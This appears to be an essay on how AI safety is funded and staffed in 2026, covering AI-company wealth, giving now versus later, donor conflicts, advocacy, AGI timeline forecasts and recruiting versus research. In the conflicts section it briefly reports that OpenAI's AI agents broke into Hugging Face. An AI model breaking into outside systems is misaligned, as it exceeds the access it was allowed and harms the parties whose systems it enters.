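The other very large fortune belongs to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. It holds 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit then committed $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI, without saying how quickly it would spend the money.

The OpenAI Foundation now lists "AI Resilience" as one of its three initial programmes, which it describes as supporting technical ways to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. This could include a lot of AI safety research, and the funder bulletin's forecast for 2026 assumes that it will. But the grants announced in autumn 2026 were for other work. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announces more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 community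 nonprofits that share $50 million.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection covers giving to all causes and assumes that both OpenAI and Anthropic go public.

### Kaufman's argument for giving now

Jeff Kaufman, who works on early detection of pandemics and usually gives away half his income, considered how to respond to the expected donations from Anthropic employees in December 2025, when the company was only rumoured to be planning to go public. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, he reasoned that a donor who expects a charity to receive a lot of money next year should think a dollar is worth more to it now.

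In his example, which fits our engineer, other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and she has $200,000 to give. If she gives it all now, the charity has $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year. If she splits it evenly, the charity has $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. Her second $100,000 would raise this year's budget by 9% but next year's by only 1%.

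To compare the plans properly, we need to know how the value of a charity's work depends on its budget. A common assumption is that it grows with the logarithm of the budget, so that every doubling adds the same amount. If the budgets in the two years are *A* and *B*, the total value is

*V* = ln *A* + ln *B*

| Plan | This year | Next year | Gain over giving nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All now | $1.2 million | $10 million | 0.182 |
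| Half each year | $1.1 million | $10.1 million | 0.105 |
| All next year | $1 million | $10.2 million | 0.020 |

Giving everything now does 1.7 times as much good as splitting the money, and nine times as much as waiting.

Suppose, though, that the new money never comes and other donors give $1 million again next year. Splitting is then better, because it raises the budget by 10% in both years and gains 2 ln 1.1, or 0.191. But that is only about 5% more than the 0.182 from giving it all now. If *q* is the probability that the $10 million arrives, giving everything now is better when

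ln 1.2 > ln 1.1 + *q* ln 1.01 + (1 − *q*) ln 1.1

which is true whenever *q* is above about 10%. So the engineer doesn't need to be at all confident about Anthropic's employees. She loses very little if she is wrong and gains a lot if she is right.

A delay has a similarly small effect. If the $10 million comes in the third year, the charity has two lean years instead of one, and she should ideally divide her gift between them. The charity can do this for her by saving half of it for the second year.

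It matters more if the money goes to other charities. A group that campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI can't expect much from people who build it, so the group may be as short of money next year as it is now. In that case, Kaufman's argument gives no reason to donate early, although the group may be a better choice overall because it will still need money after others have plenty.

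The argument also fails if the charity can't use the gift yet, because the money will sit in its account until next year, when it will be a small addition to a large budget. The engineer would do better to pay to fix whatever is holding the charity back, such as a lack of managers. For example, the charity might be able to use only $4 million of next year's $10 million, but $5 million if it hired and trained a manager now. The extra spending would add ln(5/4), or 0.223, which is more than her $200,000 achieves in the original example. Kaufman likewise thought the best early donations helped organisations prepare to use later money well.

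In the logarithmic formula, a budget that rises to $1.2 million and falls back to $1 million does no harm, but a real charity might hire two people and then have to dismiss them. A donor can reduce this risk by paying for work that ends after a year, or by giving enough to cover a new employee for longer.

Large funders may also decide to give early. If Coefficient Giving expects money to be plentiful in 2027, it should spend more of its own in 2026, until a dollar does about as much good in either year. A small donor would then gain nothing from hurrying. Berger said in a public discussion in July 2026 that Coefficient Giving wanted to "spend faster in response to these trends".

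Kaufman's advice proved good for AI safety, but partly for a reason he hadn't emphasised. The main funders expected to give about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. If the value of funding grows with the logarithm of the total, a dollar given in December 2025 did about three times as much good as one given in 2026. Most of the growth came from Coefficient Giving, and the Anthropic shares were still locked up. For a donor in December 2026, the same argument holds only if funding jumps again in 2027, and only for groups that the large funders haven't already reached.

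Some supporters of early giving have suggested ways around the lockups. Anthropic employees could borrow against their future donations, or two donors could swap donations. The engineer might give $200,000 to an AI safety group now, and an employee who cares about AI safety would promise to give the same amount in 2027 to the malaria charity the engineer would otherwise have supported. The field gets its money early, and neither donor gives more than planned. But the engineer bears the risk that the share price collapses or the employee changes their mind.

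### Preparing for money that hasn't arrived

In April 2026, seven months before the flotation, a writer on the EA Forum argued that the field should build its ability to spend money before Anthropic's staff became rich. The writer said that grantmakers were already scarce, and that new donors who found no good advice would put their shares in donor-advised funds and might leave them there. American donor-advised funds held over $326 billion in the 2024 financial year, and more than a third of accounts make no grants in a given year. The writer wanted people to become grantmakers, advise donors independently or found organisations that could use large sums. The writer was about to launch a donor-advice service, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that.

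An Anthropic employee replied that a company that prepares to go public may never do so, and that only a handful of people inside Anthropic could know whether it would. The employee thought charities should prepare for the money but not count on it. Another commenter compared the situation to FTX, guessed that perhaps hundreds of people had made damaging career choices because of its money, and advised against decisions that were hard to reverse. The advocate accepted the correction and added a prediction market's estimate of about a 75% chance that Anthropic would go public within a year.

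One commenter in an earlier discussion thread, *Possible Anthropic billionaires*, had been even more doubtful, calling it "pretty unlikely that Anthropic goes public at a time that matters". The commenter expected either AGI or the failure of Anthropic's business to come first, and thought private share sales would produce at most about $1 billion for effective altruist causes.

Anthropic has since gone public at five times the $300 billion valuation that Kaufman had used. The warning about irreversible plans was still sound. Someone who resigned in April 2026 to start an organisation for Anthropic's donors would have needed savings to last about 13 months, until most employees could give away their shares. Anthropic's position is much stronger than FTX's was, since it publishes its accounts and its shares have a market price, but a charity that relies on donations from Anthropic's employees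 is again relying on one company's stock.

The two sides are closer than they seem, because many kinds of preparation waste little if the money never comes. A researcher can assess small grants in her spare time and learn whether she is good at it. A research group can plan how it would use three times its budget, and find the managers it would want to hire, without signing any contracts. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent part of 2026 building a supply chain for the cheap phones that recipients need, and it can use those phones even if it grows only modestly. Sam Anschell of Coefficient Giving advised organisations to expect more media attention and to invest early in "high-integrity conduct", which is worth doing in any case.

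A new organisation with permanent staff, however, needs money that somebody has already committed. If an existing funder guaranteed two or three years of salaries, the founder could ask Anthropic's employees for donations without depending on them.

### Can AI wealth pay for criticism of AI companies?

Many of the new donors will own shares in a company that AI safety groups are supposed to scrutinise. The discussion thread on Anthropic's possible billionaires raised an early concern that these donors would probably think well of Anthropic and might affect what others felt able to say.

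Without being told to, employees who believe that Anthropic is good for the world will tend to fund work that fits that belief, such as technical research and tests that companies can adopt voluntarily. They will be less interested in groups that want governments to stop companies like Anthropic from training stronger models. Over time, the groups they fund will grow and hire, and young researchers will notice which opinions lead to jobs. Critics compare this to drug companies paying for research on their own drugs. Even if the researchers are all honest, an institute that needs a company's money will find it hard to publish results that threaten that company.

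There are good reasons to doubt the strongest version of this worry. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees don't all agree about AI policy. Some presumably joined because they were worried about AI, and may want outsiders to check their employer's work. Governments and other foundations also fund the field. Technical research can be valuable whoever pays for it, particularly when others can repeat the experiments.

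The field wasn't fully independent of Anthropic before the flotation either. Moskovitz was an early investor. He and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally, according to a spokesperson Pollard cites. But a nonprofit that holds the stock still has more to give away when Anthropic does well.

Stan argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on their valuations. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside groups to investigate. Redwood relies on Coefficient Giving, and the next wave of funding for groups like it depends on the value of AI companies' shares. If a serious accident caused those shares to crash, investigators could lose their funding just when governments most needed them. A crash might also slow AI development,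 which would make the shortage less dangerous, but the two effects might not cancel out.

One critic has proposed testing whether the worry is justified by checking two predictions: within five years, Anthropic stock will supply more than 40% of the money for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the rest of the field. The first result would show that nonprofits depended on the stock, but not that this had changed anyone's conclusions. The second could have other causes, such as bad management or the legal limits on how much lobbying foundations can fund. Better evidence would be a group softening or dropping a finding after a donor objected, but outsiders would rarely hear about it.

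Organisations can partly protect themselves. A donor who pays for five years in advance can't threaten to withdraw the money in the second year. A foundation that sells its shares in an AI company and buys a broad index fund no longer loses money when a watchdog's report hurts that company. Groups that test a particular company's models have the strongest reason to refuse money tied to it, and they will still need donors with no connection to the industry.

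### Research and advocacy

American tax law makes the same problem worse for groups that try to change policy. Donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) organisation, an ordinary charity, from their taxable income, but the charity can do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit, but gifts to it aren't deductible. Most foundations and donor-advised funds give mainly to 501(c)(3) charities, and Anthropic has said that nobody will use its fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Much of the new money therefore can't easily go to lobbying, even if the donors want it to.

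*Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) describes policy and advocacy as much more neglected than technical research. In 2025, the AI industry spent over $100 million lobbying the US federal government, while the largest 501(c)(4) AI safety group spent $310,000. The figures aren't fully comparable, because companies lobby about many things besides safety, and some AI safety charities do advocacy within the limits of the law. But these differences are too small to explain a gap of more than 300 to one.

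The engineer would lose her tax deduction if she gave to a lobbying group to help close this gap. Suppose the deduction would save her 30 cents for every dollar she gave. A $200,000 gift to a research charity would then cost her $140,000, the same as a $140,000 gift to a lobbying group. She should choose the lobbying group if a dollar does at least 1.43 times as much good there. If advocacy is as short of money as its supporters believe, a dollar there easily does that much good.

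Some advocates think political donations are even more effective. A commenter on *ai policy 501 c 4 recommendations for individual donors* wrote that some gifts to politicians and political action committees seemed five times as effective as gifts to the best lobbying groups, but gave no calculation. Under US law, one person can give a candidate for Congress at most $7,000 directly across the primary and general elections, so the number of donors matters as much as their wealth.

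The 2026 post *stop donating to ai safety research* urged donors to switch to advocacy. One commenter on it also described looking for AI safety work from the UK for six to twelve months and seeing only one or two suitable jobs, despite having five or six years of lobbying experience and good contacts in government. In this single case, advocacy looks like Organisation B. The opposite is true in research, where employers have money but can't find experienced people.

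More money won't help every advocacy group. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied in Washington, closed after its funding ran out in 2025. According to a sympathetic account, it failed because of hiring mistakes and because funders held advocacy to a higher standard than research. Some research also lacks money. Reviewers in the grantmaking.ai trial endorsed dozens of projects that received no funding.

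The largest recent sum for advocacy was the $40 million that Anthropic gave in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for safeguards on AI. That is about 130 times what the largest AI safety lobbying group had spent the year before, so the total shortage has shrunk. But a company is unlikely to pay for a campaign to restrict it more than it thinks wise. Campaigners for rules that Anthropic opposes still depend on people like the engineer, who has $200,000 and owns no shares in an AI company.

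## 2026: donating, researching or recruiting under different timelines

The time left before AGI affects the engineer's three options differently. A year of research produces some results within the year, recruiting takes longer, and a donation can produce results on either timescale. By December 2026, some forecasters expected AI to overtake human AI researchers within about a year, while others thought AGI was probably decades away.

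### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project brought its dates forward repeatedly during the year. In April, its forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* in August made only slight changes. In November, METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

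Within a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI and lose all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large by November. The group had good reason to change its forecast, but its model's failure is a reason to be cautious about the new dates.

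In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objected that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. An AI that can do this research might still lack the data to master other work. Tadepalli also suspected that part of the acceleration came from giving researchers more computing power for experiments.

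Longer forecasts use different milestones. Ord's milestone in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) is AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. He also reproduces Kokotajlo's forecast from that time. Some predictions have no stated milestone. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, criticizes the *State of AI Report 2026* for this, because its last prediction is just "AGI 2027".

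| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | March 2026 | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 27% by 2028, 50% by 2030, about 10% more than 25 years away |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First "general AI system" | 50% by November 2030 |
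| Ord | March 2026 | Could take over the world and doubles the speed of progress | 20% within five years, 50% by 2038, 10% more than 100 years away |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | About 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 |

The experts' dates are probably too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most, but AI experts underestimated it too. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September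 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

But Todd also found that most forecasters had correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The experts were wrong about mathematics, but that doesn't mean they are equally wrong about every kind of office work. It still makes sense to plan for AGI in 2027, in 2045 and at many dates in between.

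### Probability and leverage

Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published a rough research note in January 2026 called *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*. The note distinguishes a timeline's probability from its leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if that timeline turns out to be correct. Forethought estimated leverage for three scenarios, in which AI can do all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, but did not estimate how likely each scenario was.

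A common argument for concentrating on short timelines is that the world will be less prepared and AI more likely to take over. Forethought accepted both points but added that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. The expected benefit of an effort to prevent takeover in one scenario is therefore

*P* × *D* × *F*

where *P* is the scenario's probability, *D* is how much the effort reduces the chance of takeover, and *F* is the expected value of the future without a takeover.

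Two researchers estimated *F* by multiplying four probabilities: that a tiny group doesn't seize nearly all power, that no other catastrophe ruins the future, that enough people with good values have influence, and that society doesn't go wrong in working out or combining its values. One researcher's figures for 2027 were 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50, or about 0.21. The result for 2035 was 0.27, 29% higher. The other researcher's results were much lower, 0.044 and 0.068, but the increase was larger, at 54%. From these estimates, Forethought concluded that the future is worth about 30% to 50% more on medium timelines than on short ones.

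The main reason is that a sudden arrival in 2027 would make an extreme concentration of power more likely. For 2045, Forethought expected authoritarian governments to have more influence, which lowered the value again. The first researcher's probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 given in the note, so the advantage of medium timelines over long ones is slightly smaller than reported.

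Suppose an effort would reduce the chance of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario. The same effort has higher leverage in the 2027 scenario only if it reduces the chance there by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points. If the 2035 scenario is also twice as likely as the 2027 one, the requirement rises to between 2.6 and 3.1 points.

Forethought believed that researchers and policymakers who already know the subject could plausibly meet the first requirement, because they can start immediately. It advised large funders to focus on timelines nearer 2035, because on short timelines the field would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars before AI research was automated. More time would let funders build organisations and perhaps hire AI systems as researchers. For work on other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power, Forethought favoured focusing on timelines of ten years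 or more, because humanity is more likely to have avoided an AI takeover in those cases.

The estimates of *F* are little more than guesses. Forethought wrote that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put short timelines first. The estimates also assume that China gains ground on the United States, an assumption one reader thought the note had hardly explained. The conclusion that fewer people can start work quickly on short timelines doesn't depend on the estimates or the assumption about China.

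The advice to funders doesn't apply well to our engineer, because she has $200,000 to use rather than tens of billions, and that can pay somebody's salary next month. Anthropic's shareholders may have made money plentiful by 2035. If so, Kaufman's argument for giving before other donors supports using her money now.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

In 2026, twelve years after recommending recruitment ahead of most specialised research, Ord still thought that slow projects deserved more attention. He argued that informed people disagree widely about timelines and are often very uncertain themselves, so everyone should plan for a broad range of dates.

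Ord's main example is writing a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an influence. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close. He later met many people who said the book had inspired them to work on these risks.

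The 20% loss is specific to Ord's forecast. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, which had a median of 2030, a five-year project starting that month was more likely than not to finish too late. On the expert panel's figures, even a project that finishes in 2038 should lose less than 20%.

Short timelines also reduce the value of recruiting more than the value of writing a book. A book has delivered most of its benefit once it has influenced its readers, while a new researcher's contribution depends on how long they work. If AGI arrives six months after they start, the field gets only six months of their work. A five-year training plan can therefore lose far more than 20% of its value even if the person finishes training before AGI.

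Ord and Forethought agree that work done now has an advantage when few people are doing it. Ord thought this advantage could sometimes outweigh the risk of a slow project finishing too late. He guessed that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be their best option about half the time after they accounted for AI timelines.

Forethought and Ord differ more in what they want people to change. Forethought encourages experienced people to concentrate on short timelines. Ord thinks those already working on AI safety may be concentrating on them too much, though he thinks governments have done too little to prepare for AGI arriving early. He wants some people to specialise in urgent work while others found organisations, build research fields or train students. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord's median was still 2038, but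 he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

The two also use different deadlines. Ord argued in the interview that even an extraordinarily intelligent AI might resemble a brilliant new graduate and need six months to 20 years to become good at senior jobs. If so, people may have useful work to do for some time after AI research is automated. Mowshowitz, whose timelines are much shorter than Ord's, also recommends preparing for both possibilities. He wrote in November that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing decisive happens that year.

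### A year of research or a year of recruiting

A simple comparison shows how much the AGI date matters. The numbers are invented. Suppose that in December 2026 the engineer can already do useful research, so a year of it produces one researcher-year. If she spends the year recruiting instead, she brings in two people, who start useful work two years after the year ends. If AGI arrives *T* years from now, they produce

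2 × (*T* − 3)

researcher-years before it arrives, or none if *T* is below 3. Recruiting catches up with research when 2 × (*T* − 3) = 1, which gives *T* = 3.5, or mid-2030. The Metaculus median is a few months later.

The formula assumes that both recruits would otherwise have stayed out of the field and that both have mentors. If *c* is the share who wouldn't have joined anyway, and *m* is the share of a normal researcher's output that they manage with the mentoring available, it becomes

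2*cm* × (*T* − 3)

The table uses Forethought's three dates and counts researcher-years.

| | AGI in 2027 (*T* = 1) | AGI in 2035 (*T* = 9) | AGI in 2045 (*T* = 19) | Recruiting catches up after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year of research | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Recruiting, no losses | 0 | 12 | 32 | 3.5 years |
| Recruiting, *c* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 5 years |
| Recruiting, *c* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 13 years |

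With no losses, recruiting has a higher expected value than research even for someone with very short timelines. If she puts 90% on AGI in 2027 and 10% on 2035, she can expect 1.2 researcher-years from recruiting. The 10% chance of AGI in 2035 adds a lot to that figure because the recruits would go on working for years.

Now take two sets of probabilities. A short forecast gives 2027, 2035 and 2045 chances of 60%, 30% and 10%. A broad forecast, closer to Ord's, gives them 20%, 30% and 50%. The expected researcher-years from recruiting are:

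| | Short forecast | Broad forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No losses | 6.8 | 19.6 |
| *c* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.5 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| *c* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.98 |

If a researcher-year is worth the same whenever it happens, switching forecasts doesn't change the decision in any row. Recruiting is better in the first two rows and research is better in the last, though only slightly under the broad forecast.

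But work done now may be worth more. McAleese estimated that the field had been growing by about 40% a year. If that growth continues and the value of another researcher is inversely proportional to the size of the field, a researcher-year now is worth 1.4³, or about 2.7, times as much as one three years from now. Rounding up, let the engineer's year of research be worth 3.

Recruiting then takes longer to catch up, at 4.5 years with no losses, nine years in the middle case and 33 years in the worst case. In the middle case, research is now better on the short forecast, because 1.7 is less than 3, but recruiting is still better on the broad forecast, because 4.9 is more than 3. In each of the other two cases, the answer is the same on both forecasts. Timelines therefore matter most to someone who is moderately good at recruiting. An excellent recruiter should usually recruit, and a poor one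 should do something else, whichever forecast they believe.

The fixed factor of 3 overstates the value of recruiting on long timelines if the field grows, because growth would make the recruits' later work even less valuable. The full researcher-year assumed for the engineer's first year is also too high if she needs six months of training before she can contribute, since she would then produce only half a researcher-year.

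Recruits also need salaries. Twelve researcher-years at $150,000 each cost $1.8 million, and 32 cost $4.8 million. If the fortunes from AI companies reach the field, somebody will probably be able to pay these salaries. If there is another funding shortage like the one in 2023, some recruits may have to leave. Unlike doing your own research for a year, recruiting now is therefore partly a bet on future donations.

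### What the donation buys

The $200,000 does the most good on short timelines if it keeps someone working who would otherwise have to stop. Suppose several able researchers have run out of money and each costs $150,000 a year. The donation pays for 1.33 researcher-years, and all of that work can happen in 2027 if the engineer splits the money between two people. That is more than she would produce herself, and she can keep her job and donate again the following year.

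If there is a 50% chance that another funder would have supported the same people, the expected gain falls to 0.67 researcher-years. That is less than she would add by doing research herself for a year, if she is already good at it. So she needs to find out whether the recipients have other offers. The projects that reviewers endorsed in the grantmaking.ai trial but couldn't fund suggest that some people don't.

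Keeping an experienced researcher can also bring the same long-term benefits as recruiting a new one, without the delay. A researcher who takes a permanent job elsewhere may never come back. If one year of funding keeps a researcher in AI safety until 2035, the field gains nine years of their work, though other donors have to pay for the last eight.

If the research group from the earlier example has a budget of $8 million, the same $200,000 adds nothing, because the group already has $1 million that it can't use until it finds another mentor. Forethought's view that short timelines make money less useful fits this group well, but not a researcher whose grant is about to end.

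### Recruiting people who can start soon

LintzA (2025) argued in *The Game Board has been Flipped* that short timelines call for heavily discounting plans that take several years. LintzA suggested that even a 30% chance of AGI within four years could make short timelines a top priority, since preparing for them often has little downside if AGI comes later.

The delay in the example applies to students and other beginners. An experienced research manager may need far less time. Short timelines therefore may not favour existing researchers over all recruitment, though people often draw that conclusion from this kind of argument.

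Suppose the engineer takes three months to persuade one manager to switch fields, and the manager starts useful work three months later. If AGI arrives at the end of 2027, the field gains six months of the manager's work and loses three months of the engineer's research. Recruiting is therefore the better choice even on this very short timeline, and a good manager may also let the field hire several other people.

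The attempt could easily fail. If only one in three succeeds, the expected gain by the end of 2027 is a sixth of a year, less than the quarter she gave up. It catches up after 15 months:

(*T* − 0.5) / 3 = 0.25, so *T* = 1.25

This is still more than two years sooner than in the example with beginners. But the engineer needs to know somebody suitable, and the job has to exist. An organisation that takes eight months to hire would use up most of the advantage.

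So short timelines favour people who can do useful work soon, whether or not they are already in the field. Recruiting still makes sense if it brings in such people.

### Buying AI labour with grants

Money becomes more useful on short timelines if it can buy research from AI. Forethought pointed out that a funder could employ many equally skilled copies of an AI system without searching for each one. But it expected this to help most on longer timelines, when slower progress might leave more time to use AI researchers before much more powerful systems appeared.

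AI companies were already using AI to do some of their research in 2026. Anthropic estimated, based on ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents finished about 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI's median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices.

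Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 a year, four times the salary of a junior in the example. The engineer's $200,000 would cover one researcher's AI use for 83 days. For the group with $1 million unspent, giving all ten mentors the same amount of AI would cost $6 million a year, so the group would go from having more money than it could use to being short of money, with the same number of people.

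Whether the $6 million would be well spent depends on how much more the mentors could do. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli doubts this, calculating that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI models.

More concretely, OpenAI asked its researchers how much of the team's headcount they would give up to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. The median answer was 40%. If 60 people with the newest AI can do the work of 100 people with the older one, each of them does 1.67 times as much. If that extra two-thirds of a researcher-year costs the full $600,000 a year, each full extra researcher-year costs about $900,000. If the sevenfold figure were right, the same money would add six researcher-years at $100,000 each, which is less than a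 junior's salary.

The $900,000 figure is probably too high, because researchers would also spend money on the older model, and because the answer leaves out whatever that model already contributed. People also struggle to judge such trades, as 80,000 Hours found when it asked employers to put a price on their staff. Still, asking people what they would give up seems a better test than asking them to pick a multiple in an emoji poll. Based on the OpenAI figures, paying an able researcher who would otherwise stop looks cheaper than buying AI, and AI looks more attractive when no such researcher is available.

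The price also depends on the difficulty of the task. In a December 2025 essay, Ord estimated that OpenAI's o3 cost $40 per hour of human work at its cheapest, but $350 per hour on the longest tasks it could complete in half its attempts. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour. The models are now old, and Ord warned that the OpenAI prices were partly estimates. If the pattern still holds, a grant can buy plenty of routine coding but much less of the hardest work.

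People still have to choose the experiments and check the results, so grants for AI labour help most when given to experienced researchers who have more ideas than they can test. This partly supports the claim that short timelines favour existing researchers, but it also gives donors a way to help those researchers.

However, outside groups may not be able to buy the best AI. LintzA expected companies to keep their strongest models internal for longer, which would leave outsiders with weaker tools. He recommended building organisations that could adopt new AI tools quickly, and suggested funders might pay for researchers to use expensive models. A safety group that knows how to use these tools well can use a late donation within weeks, even if it has no time left to hire.

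### What student organisers should do

Students who run university AI safety groups choose between research and recruiting every term. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups*, written in early 2025, advised them to look for graduate students and skilled researchers who could make a meaningful contribution within two to three years. It recommended small, selective programmes over large events, and suggested steering technically skilled students towards AI policy if they couldn't contribute to technical research within three years.

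A commenter thought this undervalued undergraduates. The commenter argued that people with little experience in AI safety had often produced some of the field's best work, and that undergraduates might be the better choice if the goal was a big contribution within two years. Neither side gave data. An organiser can test individual students with a short research project, and would probably learn more from the results than from their year of study.

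The typical beginner takes longer. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, by an organiser at the University of Chicago, estimates that a very junior student needs at least three years to reach an organisation that does good research, though a first research project with the group can save about a year. If an organiser spends a year recruiting two such students and they start useful work three years later, together they do more than a year of research before AGI only if it is more than four and a half years away, after mid-2031. The Chicago organiser thought university groups mattered most if AGI was five or more years away, but admitted to being biased by doubts about very short timelines.

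The 2025 advice was also that organisers already doing useful research should protect their time for it. The most impactful careers to come out of these groups had often been the organisers' own. One person who had started a club in college later regretted much of the time spent on it, because their direct work had turned out to be more useful. Organisers can sometimes do both, for instance by running a reading group on papers they need for their own research.

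Even so, the advice was to hand a group over rather than let it close, because new students arrive every year and finding a successor is much easier than restarting a group that has closed. The same document quoted Kokotajlo's forecast of a 38% chance that AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs by the end of 2026, which hadn't happened by early December. An organiser who closed a group in early 2025 because of such forecasts would have turned away students who, on the two-to-three-year estimate, could be starting useful work in 2027.
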